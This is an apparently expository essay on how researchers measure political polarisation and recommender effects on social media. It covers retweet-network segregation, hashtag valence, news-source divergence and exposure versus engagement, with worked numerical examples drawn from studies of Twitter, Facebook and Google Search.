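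The largest known change of this kind followed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compared two nationally representative American surveys, weighting people by how often they said they posted about politics. In 2020, Democratic voters led Republicans by about 45 percentage points in posts on Twitter. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points. Democrats still visited the platform but posted far less.

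A swing of that size could by itself change modularity considerably. As a rough illustration, suppose each party's share of the link ends equals its share of the posts, and 2% of links cross party lines in both years. With shares of 72.5% and 27.5%, modularity is about 0.38. With shares of 47.5% and 52.5%, it is about 0.48. The platform would look much more segregated in 2024 even though the share of cross-party links had not changed.

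Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, found the same shift to the right between 2020 and 2024 in the news sites that Twitter users linked to. They could follow 6,786 people who posted at least ten times in both years. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 96% still did in 2024, as did 87% of those who leaned right. This suggests that the audience changed mainly because different people were posting. However, the 6,786 are a tiny fraction of the 3.6 million accounts in the 2020 data, and the 2024 collection was much smaller, so many people who seem to have stopped posting may just be missing from it.

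When Di Martino and colleagues combined the 2024 users of Twitter and Bluesky, the spread of political leanings resembled that of Twitter in 2020. They compared the two only by eye, but the resemblance fits the idea that people who once shared a platform now use separate ones. An audit of one platform can therefore also understate division. If nearly everyone on the left moved to Bluesky, division within Twitter might fall because hardly anyone was left to disagree, even though the public as a whole had become more separated.

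### Long-run series

Even the longest records are hard to interpret because users and their activity change. In *A Long-Term Analysis of Polarization on Twitter*, Garimella and Weber (2017) found that polarisation among American users rose by 10% to 20% in relative terms from 2009 to 2016. They looked at whether people followed both sides, retweeted both sides and used hashtags that both sides shared. The retweet and hashtag data came from 679,000 people who had retweeted leading politicians or parties.

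Their retweet measure starts each user with one imaginary retweet of each side, adds the real ones, and calculates the left's share, *l*. The user's polarisation is 2 × |0.5 − *l*|. A user with one real retweet of the left and none of the right has a share of 2/3 and scores 0.33. With nine of the left and none of the right, the share is 10/11 and the score is 0.82. Both users are completely one-sided, so the average could rise merely because people retweeted more.

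The sample may have changed too. Garimella and Weber collected each user's latest 3,200 tweets in December 2016. For someone who tweeted ten times a day, that covers less than a year, so the data for the early years come mostly from people who tweeted little. The data on whom people followed don't have this second problem and show a similar rise, so the trend is probably not just an artefact. But I would not treat 10% to 20% as a precise estimate.

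*The Ebb and Flow of Controversial Debates on Social Media* (2017) applied the random walk score to daily retweet networks on controversial topics from 2011 to 2016 and found no consistent long-term trend. Scores were usually higher on busier days. In random networks this score falls with size, so size alone would have made scores lower on those days.

Gronow and Malkamäki (2024), in *Political polarisation in turbulent times*, calculated weekly scores for Finland from April 2015 to March 2023, about five months after Musk bought Twitter. They sorted users into ideological groups by their retweets about political parties, then measured segregation between those groups on other topics. On immigration, the adaptive E-I index for the conservative right and the liberal left was at first between 0.20 and 0.50. It began climbing in 2018 and reached between 0.80 and 0.95. The climb began years before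 the purchase, when many conservative users joined the discussion, so newcomers may account for much of it.

Records that cover later years are less suitable. *Politicized Attention Shifts Amplify Polarization in the Information Ecosystem during California Wildfires* (2026) continues into 2025, and its score for the polarisation of users' stances rose from about 0.33 in 2023 to 0.54 in the part of 2025 it covers. But it follows a single topic, and the 2025 data include the Los Angeles fires in January. No published series seems to measure retweet segregation across politics in general, with the same method and users, from before the change of ownership until after the migration to other platforms.

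### Automated accounts

Bots (accounts run by software) can also change a score even when people's behaviour stays the same. Suppose people make 1,000 retweets and 60 of them (6%) cross party lines. If bots add 500 retweets within parties, the cross-party share drops to 4%. If the platform then deletes the bots, the share returns to 6%, and an auditor might wrongly credit a new recommender with reducing segregation.

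The effect of bots depends on whether a study counts retweets or pairs of accounts. If the 500 retweets came from ten bots that each retweeted one account 50 times, they would add only ten links to a network like Conover's, where repeated retweets count once. *BOTTER* (2021) found a similar contrast in real data. Removing the likely bots, 10% of users, cut total retweets by 40% but affected the network's connectivity no more than removing random users did.

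The number of bots does not reliably indicate their influence. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) used a model to estimate how far bots shifted opinion in several Twitter debates. In the US presidential debate data, bots caused a large shift against Donald Trump, even though pro-Trump bots outnumbered anti-Trump ones. In the Brexit data, bots had almost no effect.

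Removing bots before calculating a score is sensible, but bot-detection tools can themselves create false changes. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found higher average bot scores on Twitter after the takeover, but notes that humans leaving the platform could explain the rise without any new bots. The study rated all accounts after the purchase, even those whose tweets dated from earlier in 2022, so any bots Twitter had already deleted were missing from the earlier months. This would make the rise look larger than it was. Garimella and Weber did not try to detect bots, reasoning that Twitter would have suspended most of them before the data were collected. That reasoning would hold better for bots from 2010 than for those from 2016, so the later years of their series may contain more bots.

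## What do hashtags and shared links add?

A retweet network shows whose posts people pass on, but not what the posts contain. Hashtags and links to news sites provide some of that information. A hashtag shows which conversation someone wanted to join, and a news link shows where their material came from. If a recommender had split a political audience, an auditor might expect left-wing and right-wing users to differ more and more in the hashtags they use and the sites they link to.

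News links are better evidence of polarisation than hashtags, because people often use hashtags to reach their opponents. But the common ways of comparing news links can show a growing divide even when nobody's preferences have changed.

### Scoring a hashtag

Conover and colleagues gave each hashtag in their 2010 data a score called valence, which is −1 if only the left uses the tag and 1 if only the right does:

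valence = 2*r* / (*l* + *r*) − 1

Here *r* is the tag's share of the hashtags that right-wing users posted, and *l* is its share of those that left-wing users posted. The progressive tag #p2 accounted for 6,269 of the left's 26,341 hashtags (23.8%) and 3,153 of the right's 53,880 (5.85%). Its valence is therefore 2 × 0.0585 / (0.238 + 0.0585) − 1 = −0.605.

| Hashtag | Uses by the left | Uses by the right | Valence |
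|---|---|---|---|
| #dems | 953 | 194 | −0.818 |
| #p2 | 6,269 | 3,153 | −0.605 |
| #gop | 736 | 1,951 | 0.128 |
| #tcot | 2,949 | 13,574 | 0.384 |
| #twisters | 41 | 990 | 0.843 |

The formula uses each hashtag's share of a side's total because the right posted about twice as many hashtags as the left. For example, the right used #gop almost three times as often as the left, but the tag made up 3.6% of the right's hashtags and 2.8% of the left's, so it was nearly neutral.

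A hashtag's valence depends on who uses it, not on what they think of its subject. For example, #sarahpalin had a moderately left-wing valence, although Sarah Palin was a prominent Republican. Critics presumably used it more than supporters, who had tags such as #palin12.

To compare people instead of tags, Conover and colleagues counted how often each user had posted each hashtag and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of users' counts. The similarity is 1 if two users post the same tags in the same proportions and 0 if they share no tags. For example, one user might post #tcot three times and #teaparty four times, while another posts #tcot four times and #gop three times. Multiplying their counts for #tcot, the only tag they share, gives 3 × 4 = 12. This is divided by the length of each user's list of counts, which is the square root of the summed squares, or √(3² + 4²) = 5 for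 both users. The similarity is therefore 12/(5 × 5), or 0.48.

In the retweet network, the average similarity in hashtag use between pairs of users was 0.31 within the mostly right-wing cluster, 0.20 within the mostly left-wing cluster, and 0.13 between clusters. So the two groups that seldom retweeted each other also used different hashtags, which supports the view that the split was political. In the mention network, by contrast, pairs from different groups averaged 0.26, more than the 0.22 within one of the groups.

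Still, 0.13 is not far below 0.20, considering how rarely people retweeted the other side. The gap is probably this small because many people posted the other side's hashtags.

### Borrowing the other side's hashtags

Conover and colleagues use the term "content injection" for adding opponents' hashtags to a tweet in order to reach them. One tweet they quote recommended "an outstanding progressive voice" and carried the conservative tag #tcot as well as the progressive tag #p2. Another linked to an anti-abortion story and added #p2 to a string of conservative tags.

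This behaviour can make opponents look alike. If a progressive posts #p2 ten times and a conservative posts #tcot ten times, their similarity is 0. If the conservative then adds #p2 to all ten tweets, it rises to 0.71, though they still disagree about everything. Conversely, when some progressives started the separate tag #p21, their hashtags became less like those of the right, but their opinions need not have changed.

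A rise in hashtag similarity after a change to a recommender could therefore mean more agreement or more arguing, and the tags alone won't show which. Lists of partisan tags also need continual updating as slang changes, and they work poorly on platforms with different conventions, according to *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (Ameen and Healey, 2026).

### Giving a news site a partisan score

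News links are easier to compare across platforms, because a link to the *New York Times* leads to the same newspaper on X and Bluesky. But the researcher needs to know each news site's political leaning.

One method is to look at who shares it. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, scored sites by the proportions of registered Republicans and Democrats who had linked to them on Twitter. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, did this on a much larger scale. They matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored over 129,000 websites from links shared between 2011 and 2022. Their formula is

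audience score = (*R* − *D*) / (*R* + *D*)

where *R* is the share of Republicans who shared the site and *D* is the share of Democrats who did. If 3% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats shared a site, it would score (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. This is the valence formula in another form, except that it counts people, so someone who shares a site 500 times has no more influence than someone who shares it once.

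An audience score describes a site's readers, not its articles. If Republicans avoid a newspaper because of its reputation, its score will lean left whatever it prints. An audit that uses these scores can also become circular, because a recommender that changes who shares a site also changes the site's score. Auditors should therefore calculate the scores from data that predate the recommender.

The other method is to have someone judge the content. AllSides, a company that rates media bias, places news sites on a five-point scale, which Ameen and Healey code from −2 for far left to 2 for far right. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes similar ratings for thousands of sites. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, used the language model GPT-4o to rate each site from −5 to 5 and checked its ratings against established measures. However,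 raters can revise their ratings, and a revision can look like a change in what people share.

Neither method gives any information about people who don't share news. Ameen and Healey collected about 1.3 million political posts from Bluesky and Truth Social, a platform popular with Donald Trump's supporters, and scored the links using AllSides ratings of 104 news sites. The posts contained only about 56,000 citations of those sites, so at least 95% of the posts couldn't be scored by their links. Their solution is to group posts by the meaning of their text, use the links to work out which groups lean left or right, and then score every post by its wording.

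### Comparing what left and right link to

Source divergence is the difference between the mixes of news sites that left and right audiences link to. The simplest way to measure it is to subtract one side's average site score from the other's. But this can miss differences between the mixes, because a group that shares only centrist sites has the same average as one that divides its links equally between the far left and the far right.

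Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the complete mixes. Call the left's mix *P* and the right's *Q*, and let *M* be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

where each sum runs over all the sites. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 bit if they have no site in common. If a link is equally likely to come from either side, the divergence is how much you learn about which side shared it, on average, from seeing the site's name.

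Suppose there are only three outlets. The left sends 60% of its links to outlet A, 30% to B and 10% to C, and the right sends 10% to A, 30% to B and 60% to C. The average mix is 35%, 30% and 35%. For the left, the calculation is

- Outlet A: 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.35) = 0.467
- Outlet B: 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) = 0
- Outlet C: 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.35) = −0.181

These add up to 0.286. The right's mix is a mirror image, so its total is the same, and the divergence is 0.29 bits.

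Now suppose that outlet B closes and both sides go on sharing A and C exactly as before. The left's links are now 86% to A and 14% to C, and the right's are the reverse. The divergence rises by more than 40%, to 0.41 bits, only because an outlet that both sides shared equally has closed. Each side still shares its preferred outlet six times as often as the other. Average scores have the same flaw. If A scores −1, B scores 0 and C scores 1, the gap between the two sides' averages grows from 1.0 to 1.43.

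An auditor can avoid this by counting only outlets that were available throughout, which gives a divergence of 0.41 both before and after. The same problem can arise when an outlet stays open but puts up a paywall, leaves the platform or loses its place on a rater's list.

Chance also inflates the divergence when there are few links. Suppose two people with identical tastes each share one link, choosing between two outlets by tossing a coin. Half the time they choose different outlets and the divergence is 1 bit, so it averages 0.5 bits despite their identical tastes. As with retweet networks, researchers can estimate this effect by shuffling, here by assigning people to the two sides at random, and then subtract it.

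### Twitter's news links in 2016 and 2020

*Political polarization of news media and influencers on Twitter* (Flamino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of this kind over time and covers two American presidential elections. It uses tweets that named the candidates and were posted between June and election day, with 171 million tweets from 11 million users in 2016 and 702 million from 20 million users in 2020. It categorises the news links using AllSides ratings, and Media Bias/Fact Check for sites that AllSides did not cover.

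Among tweets with news links, the share linking to centrist outlets fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2020. The share rose from 24% to 45% for left-leaning outlets and from 3% to 6% for right-leaning ones. Most of the centrist decline occurred because AllSides, which rates outlets' political leaning, changed CNN's rating from centrist to left-leaning. In 2020, more than twice as many tweets linked to CNN as to the most popular outlet still rated centrist. The new rating made people who shared CNN in both years appear to move left, even if they hadn't changed what they shared.

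Extreme material came to make up a smaller share of the tweets. Outlets that fact-checkers had flagged for fabricated stories fell from 10% to 6%, and outlets with an extreme right-wing bias fell from 13% to 6%. An auditor who counted only extreme content would have concluded that Twitter was becoming less polarised.

Flamino and colleagues also studied influencers, the accounts that did most to spread each category of news. These accounts belonged to news organisations, politicians and private individuals. The researchers connected every pair of influencers according to how similar their retweeters were, using all retweets, not just those with news links. In both years the influencers formed two groups, one around right-leaning, right-wing and fabricated news, and the other around the centre and left.

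The groups were further apart in 2020. Modularity rose from 0.401 to 0.465, and the normalised cut fell from 0.285 to 0.052. The normalised cut compares the strength of the connections between the groups with each group's total, and a lower number means more separation. These scores are better evidence of a growing division than the fall in centrist links because they are based on who retweeted whom, so a change in CNN's rating affects them less. The ratings did, however, help determine which influencers the study included.

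Only 14% of the users in the 2020 data had also appeared in 2016, and Flamino and colleagues attribute much of the increase in users' polarisation to this turnover. But they still found an increase when they analysed only users and influencers present in both years, so some of it seems to reflect changes in whom people chose to retweet.

These findings don't show what effect the recommender had. Twitter had already introduced its feed algorithm by the summer of 2016, so the study has no period without a recommender for comparison. The campaigns, the candidates and Twitter's rules on disinformation also changed between the two elections it compares.

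### News links across several platforms

Recent studies cover more platforms and mainly find that whole platforms now lean left or right. The sites cited in Ameen and Healey's Bluesky posts had an average AllSides score of −1.34, compared with 1.25 on Truth Social. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024), which analysed 117 million posts about the 2020 election from nine platforms, calls such politically uniform platforms "echo platforms".

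Mosleh and colleagues collected nearly 11 million posts with news links, most of them from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They compared posts by the same user to rule out differences in popularity between users. Links attracted more likes and reshares when the news site's political leaning, liberal or conservative, matched that of most news on the platform. The correlation was 0.78, although with only seven platforms it could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

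An engagement-based recommender might strengthen this pattern by promoting whatever the majority already likes. But a pattern in engagement doesn't prove that a recommender caused it. Mosleh and colleagues also found that a user's links to low-quality sites got more engagement than the same user's links to high-quality ones. This was true on all seven platforms and particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Without Mastodon for comparison, the result could have been mistaken for an effect of the other platforms' algorithms.

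Di Martino and colleagues compared six platforms, four of them in both 2020 and 2024. They used a single set of Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for both years, so a rating change like CNN's could not affect their results. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of news links on Twitter going to left-wing sites fell from 16% to 10%, and the share going to centre-left sites from 48% to 34%. As the comparison of users in the previous section suggested, these falls probably came more from a change in who was posting than from users changing their minds.

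Their Facebook results are a real example of the problem with outlet B, in reverse. The number of links to centrist sites in the data fell by 71% between 2020 and 2024, but their proportion roughly doubled because links to left-wing and right-wing sites fell by more than 90%. The higher proportion could be mistaken for moderation. The researchers also had to switch to a different Meta research tool between the two elections, so even the drop in numbers may be poor evidence of how much news people shared.

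Di Martino and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each platform's users in 2020 with its users in 2024. An audit would instead compare left and right audiences on one platform, before and after a change to its recommender. As with segregation, it would also need to cover other platforms, because left and right users may have moved to different ones.

### The same newspaper, different articles

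The methods described so far treat all links to a newspaper alike, whichever article they lead to. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) show in *Curation Bubbles* that this can hide a great deal of division. A curation bubble is a group of people who share material that suits their side, taken from many sources, including some that usually suit the other side.

Green and colleagues scored news sites and individual stories by the politics of the people who shared them in 2017 and 2018, using about 1.6 million Twitter accounts matched to voter records. After filtering, they had 369,675 political stories from 718 sites. The *Wall Street Journal* scored −0.34 on a scale from −1 (most Democratic) to 1 (most Republican), close to the average of −0.39 for all the political news in the sample. It looked moderate because two partisan audiences were sharing different parts of it. Its stories with the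 most Republican audiences were mainly conservative opinion pieces, while those with the most Democratic audiences were news reports, typically about something bad for Republicans.

Sites with clearly partisan audiences had fewer such exceptions. Only about 5% of *New York Times* stories had an audience substantially different from the paper's usual one. One was an editorial condemning the shooting of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman. It scored 0.25, while the newspaper as a whole scored −0.59.

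These differences could have been noise, or the result of people sharing articles to mock them. To check, Green and colleagues had graduate students and postdoctoral researchers judge which party's supporters would like each of 1,000 stories more. Their judgements correlated at 0.75 with the story scores and 0.55 with the site scores, so the story scores do seem to reflect the content. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary news, because the sample deliberately included many stories whose audience was unusual for the site.

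The practice also occurs outside the United States. *Analyzing User Ideologies and Shared News During the 2019 Argentinian Elections* (2023) found that supporters of the centre-left and the centre-right both shared articles from *La Nación*, a newspaper with a right-wing bias, but centre-right supporters chose articles that were more favourable to their own side.

In the three-outlet example, outlet B added nothing to the divergence because both sides sent it 30% of their links. But suppose the left shared only B's news reports and the right shared only its opinion pieces. Counting these as two separate sources raises the divergence from 0.29 bits to 0.59. An auditor who compared only outlets would miss about half of the divergence, along with any change in which parts of B each side shared. If a recommender started showing each side the parts of B it already liked, and people shared them,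 the divergence between outlets would stay at 0.29.

Counting individual stories only partly solves the problem, because most stories get few shares, which inflates the divergence by chance, and the stories change from month to month. Sorting articles into a few stable types, such as news and opinion, would be a reasonable compromise.

Story-level data also can't show who is responsible for a bubble. Green and colleagues use "curation" for both the ranking of a feed and people's own choices, and could not separate the two. They think stories would be very unlikely to reach such unusual audiences unless users were deliberately picking them out for their followers. That seems right, but a recommender could still be making the effect stronger.

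### Links that people share without opening

A shared link is also weak evidence of what someone has read. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020, and found that people had not clicked on about 75% of the links they forwarded. People shared without clicking more often when the content was politically extreme or matched their own views, and partisans did so more than neutral users. According to Penn State, where the lead researchers work, the links had been shared extensively, so the figure may differ for less popular stories.

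Source divergence is a fair description of what the two sides circulate, even when people forward headlines without opening the articles, because they still chose to pass them on. It may even be a better sign of party loyalty than of reading habits, since people can share a headline just to show which side they are on. But shared links don't reliably show what a person reads. If source divergence doubled after a change to a recommender, people might be reading much the same articles as before and forwarding different headlines.

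### When posts with links reach fewer people

A platform can also influence how many links there are to count. Suppose a recommender begins to demote posts that contain links, perhaps to keep users on the site. If every link lost the same share of its audience and people kept posting as before, users would see fewer links, but the mix of links they saw would stay the same.

People would probably not all respond the same way, though. Casual users might stop posting news while committed partisans carried on. In the three-outlet example, if links to outlet B fell by half on both sides and links to A and C did not change, the divergence would rise from 0.29 to 0.34 bits. The recommender would have caused this rise by discouraging people from sharing an outlet that both sides used, without making either side's taste in news more partisan.

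Others would get around the demotion, perhaps by posting a screenshot of the headline or putting the link in a reply. Retweets of the main post would then contain no link, so the story would be missing from the data even as it spread.

The share of political tweets that link to news can change a lot. In Flamino and colleagues' data, it fell from 18% in 2016 to 10% in 2020. The study does not test why, and demotion is only one possibility. The number of tweets also quadrupled, and many of the extra ones may have been just comments. An auditor should therefore report how many links each side shared, and to which outlets, alongside any divergence score. A rise in divergence is more convincing if the number of links stayed steady than if it fell by half.

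## Do sharing patterns show what people were shown?

Sharing patterns only partly show what people were shown. A retweet is good evidence that someone saw one particular post, but it is little help in working out the rest of that person's feed, which is what a recommender controls. Studies that recorded both exposure and engagement have mostly found that people's choices were more partisan than what they saw. The gap varies too much between platforms for an auditor to simply correct for it, and in some data people's choices were less partisan than what they saw.

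### What a retweet leaves out

Most users rarely retweet. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 Pew Research Center report in which the least active 75% of American Twitter users posted a median of zero times a month, counting retweets and replies. A retweet network therefore omits most of the audience, even though the recommender also chose posts for them.

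Active users also don't share most of what they see. In the invented example of X's feed, partisan users saw 100,000 posts and retweeted 1,700, so they didn't retweet more than 98% of what they saw. The posts people react to aren't a reliable guide to the rest. Facebook (2020) published lists of the American news publishers and Pages (public profiles) that reached the most people in one week of the presidential campaign. These lists were very different from the list of Pages with the most engagement.

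A retweet link also doesn't show how the post reached the person who retweeted it. Suppose Ann writes a post, Ben retweets it, and Cara sees Ben's retweet and retweets it too. Twitter's data credit both retweets to Ann. *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) describes how this turns a chain of people into a star, with everyone joined directly to the original author. If Ann is conservative and the other two are liberal, the network gains two links between conservatives and liberals, and Cara looks like someone who reads conservatives, even though she may follow only liberals.

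The recommender might also have shown Cara the post. The link in the data would be the same, so an auditor could not tell whether the post came from a friend or the recommender. Assuming it came from a friend would often be wrong. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) write in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* that at least half of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user does not follow.

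DeVerna and colleagues tested how much the missing routes matter by reconstructing them. For each reshare, they picked a likely source among the people who had already posted the message, favouring those with many followers and those who had shared it recently. They built 900 versions of a Twitter network and 900 of a Bluesky network under different assumptions, then ranked the accounts in each by how many reshares they had received. The average correlations with the ranking in the platform's own data were between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky and between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter, where 1 would mean that the reconstruction made no difference to the ranking.

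The reconstruction also changed which groups of accounts a standard splitting method found, and segregation scores depend on those groups. But nobody outside the platforms knows the true routes. Even a platform's own records can be ambiguous, for example when someone opens several people's reshares of a post before sharing it. The experiment therefore shows that the assumed routes affect the results, but not which version of the network is right.

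### The small group that does most of the posting

Shore, Baek and Dellarocas (2016) argue in *Network structure and patterns of information diversity on Twitter* that earlier studies of divided networks may have mistaken a small group's behaviour for everyone's. Their criticism applies to Adamic and Glance's study of bloggers and Conover and colleagues' study of hashtag users. Both samples were already active in partisan politics, so their division is not surprising.

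Shore and colleagues used a much wider sample of 908,565 tweets from 215,174 accounts. It covered nearly every tweet that linked to any of 119 major news sites during 300 hours in September 2009. They scored each site by the politics of its visitors. For each account, they compared the average slant of the links it posted with that of the links posted by the accounts it followed. Twitter had no feed algorithm in 2009, so the average for the followed accounts is a fair measure of what the feed offered, though not of what the user read.

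If one account's feed was one point further right or left than another's, the links it posted were on average about 0.67 points further in the same direction, or 0.72 after adjusting for other differences between the accounts. A smaller check with data from 2017 gave 0.59, or 0.75 after adjustment. The typical account therefore posted links to more moderate sites than those in its feed.

The most prominent accounts, by contrast, posted more extreme material than they received. Shore and colleagues looked separately at the 1,956 accounts, less than 1% of the sample, that were in the top 5% both for followers and for news links posted. Among these accounts, a difference of one point in their feeds went with a difference of 1.17 points in their own links. They also found that a small core of such popular and prolific accounts produced most of the tweets that people received.

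A study that samples these accounts can describe the supply of political material reasonably well but its audience badly. An ordinary user might read the core's partisan links every day but post only an occasional link to a mainstream newspaper.

But the finding about moderation is an average, and many accounts did not fit it. Accounts' own links varied more in slant than their feeds did (a standard deviation of 0.39 against 0.23), partly because at least half of the accounts posted only one link. Shore and colleagues estimate that their sample, though wide, contained only about 2.5% of monthly users, and they can't say how the rest would compare. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, which combined surveys with browsing histories from Europe and the United States, found a vast gap between people who care about politics and people who ignore it. People who post political news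 are probably in the first group.

### Facebook during the 2020 election

The largest comparison of exposure and engagement used Facebook's own records. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, analysed aggregated data on 208 million American users. As Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, explains, they took about 640,000 political news links from 35,000 sites, all posted between September 2020 and January 2021 and shared more than 100 times. They defined three audiences for each link:

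- The potential audience could have seen the link in their feeds.
- The exposed audience had a post with the link appear in their feeds.
- The engaged audience clicked on the post, reacted to it, commented on it or reshared it.

They compared the three with an index of audience segregation, which is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same sources and 1 if they have none in common. Suppose 100 conservatives and 100 liberals each read one of two news sites. Site A attracts 80 of the conservatives and 20 of the liberals, and site B attracts the rest. The average conservative reads a site whose audience is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% conservative. The figure for the average liberal is 32%. The index is the difference, 0.36.

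For whole news sites, exposed audiences scored about 0.35, nearly the same as in this example. Potential audiences were less segregated than exposed audiences, and engaged audiences were more segregated. An auditor who had only clicks and reshares would therefore have overestimated how far apart liberals' and conservatives' feeds were.

The increase in segregation from potential to exposed audiences is disputed. Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, pointed out in the letter *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023) that it appears when the study measures segregation by site, but not when it measures by article. Segregation by article was higher overall, but did not differ meaningfully before and after Facebook's ranking. In a post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing suggests that links to sites such as YouTube and Reddit may have ranked low. These sites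 carry material for both sides, so counting each as a single source makes the potential audience look more mixed than it was. The same problem arises with the *Wall Street Journal*, whose liberal and conservative readers shared different articles.

In their published reply, González-Bailón and Lazer argue that the average for articles hides opposite effects. Ranking made audiences more segregated for articles posted by individual users and by Pages, but considerably less segregated for articles posted in Facebook groups. Messing accepts these differences but considers the increases small. Ranking seems to have had little effect on the overall segregation of articles, though it changed the audiences for particular kinds of post.

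The finding about engagement is also better supported for sites than for articles. According to a caption from the original paper, quoted in Messing's post, the difference between potential and engaged audiences is visible only for whole sites.

Most people's Facebook feeds were not limited to like-minded sources. Another study in the same project, which Iyer summarises, found that only 20.6% of American users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and groups. That figure covers all posts, including holiday photographs. Links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw.

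These results are out of date. Facebook has since added posts that its algorithm picks from outside a user's connections, and DeVerna and colleagues cite a figure suggesting that people spend only 17% of their Facebook time on friends' content. Many more people could therefore see a given article than in 2020, and the recommender has more influence over which of them do.

### Google Search in 2018 and 2020

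Google's results differed much less by party than people's own choices did. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the search results shown on their screens. Other records showed which results they followed and which websites they visited, whether or not they came from Google. The search results came from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020, both US election years.

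The researchers used Twitter audience scores for news sites, which run from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). They subtracted the average score for strong Democrats from the average for strong Republicans.

| News sites | Partisan gap in 2018 | Partisan gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from search results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

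In both years, the gap in what people visited was more than three times the gap in what Google showed them. In 2020, the gap in search results was a little larger than the difference between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, while the gap in visits was equal to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart, a site further to the right.

A few people also accounted for much of the engagement with unreliable news. In 2020, about 25% of participants accounted for 90% of the unreliable news seen in search results, and about 7% accounted for 90% of the unreliable news followed from those results. On Twitter, too, the most visible behaviour came from a minority.

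What Google showed people still depended on the search terms they chose. Differences in those terms, in age and in other characteristics explained much of the small gap in exposure. A search engine also differs from a feed, which supplies posts without a request. Visiting a site is not the same as sharing it, so the ratio of three to one is not a valid correction for a retweet network. The study is good evidence that partisan behaviour can coexist with fairly uniform exposure, but its data on Google come from 2018 and 2020.

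### Separating the follow network from the recommender

Even a complete record of someone's feed does not show how much of its slant is due to the recommender. A conservative who follows 500 conservatives will see mostly conservative posts in a chronological feed too. Duskin and colleagues separated the recommender's influence from that of the accounts a user follows on Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, using automated accounts that read both the chronological and the recommended feeds.

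They created 20 accounts, two for each of the ten candidates in five close Senate races, and had each account follow its candidate. Every account then followed about a dozen more users a day from September to November. One account in each pair chose them at random from the people its existing friends had retweeted, and the other took them from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. The accounts never posted, liked or shared anything. Twitter restricted two accounts, which left 18.

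The researchers saved the top of each account's recommended and chronological feeds twice a day from 2 to 25 November, taking about 50 tweets from each feed and collecting 90,544 in total. They rated each tweet's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right) according to which influential political accounts that author retweeted. They then measured which way each account's network leaned by averaging the ratings of the users it followed.

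The recommender moved the average author 0.12 points to the right. The follow network had an effect up to about 13 times as large. Compared with an account whose network leaned left, an account with a balanced network saw authors 0.69 points further right, and one with a right-leaning network saw authors 1.54 points further right.

The recommender shifted feeds to the right for all three kinds of network. The distance between left-wing and right-wing users' feeds could therefore change only if one group's feeds moved further than the other's. An auditor looking for growing segregation might find none, even though the recommender had made every group's feed more right-wing.

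Other effects of the recommender were much larger, and they differed between the groups:

| Leaning of the follow network | Accounts | Links per 100 tweets, chronological | Links per 100 tweets, recommended | Sessions with an election rumour, chronological | Sessions with an election rumour, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 19.3 | 1.2 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Balanced | 8 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 2.6% | 6.0% |
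| Right | 5 | 19.5 | 2.1 | 14.2% | 28.3% |

The rumours were false, misleading or unsupported stories about how the election was run. Right-leaning accounts saw a rumour in twice as many sessions with the recommender as without it, while the changes for the other two groups could be due to chance. A retweet network would not reveal this change if people saw the rumours without retweeting them.

The fall in links is a problem for any audit based on shared news. Across all 18 accounts, the chronological feeds contained about 21 links per 100 tweets and the recommended feeds fewer than 4. This gives some support to the previous section's concern about recommenders that demote links. On Twitter in 2022, shared links could capture only a small part of what the recommender showed people.

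There are several reasons not to treat 0.12 as the recommender's general effect. Eighteen accounts is a small sample. Real users also like and click on posts, and the recommender learns from this. The passive accounts show only what it did with information about whom they followed. Half of the follow networks came from Twitter's own suggestions as well, so part of what the study counts as the network's influence was the work of another algorithm. (An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that these suggestions produced less one-sided networks than copying friends' retweets did.)

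Author ratings also rely on sharing data. An author who never retweets political accounts scores 0, the same as one who retweets both sides equally. For accounts with left-leaning networks, the recommender cut the proportion of tweets about the election from 30.5% to 24.9%. Some of the apparent shift to the right in their feeds may therefore be a shift away from politics.

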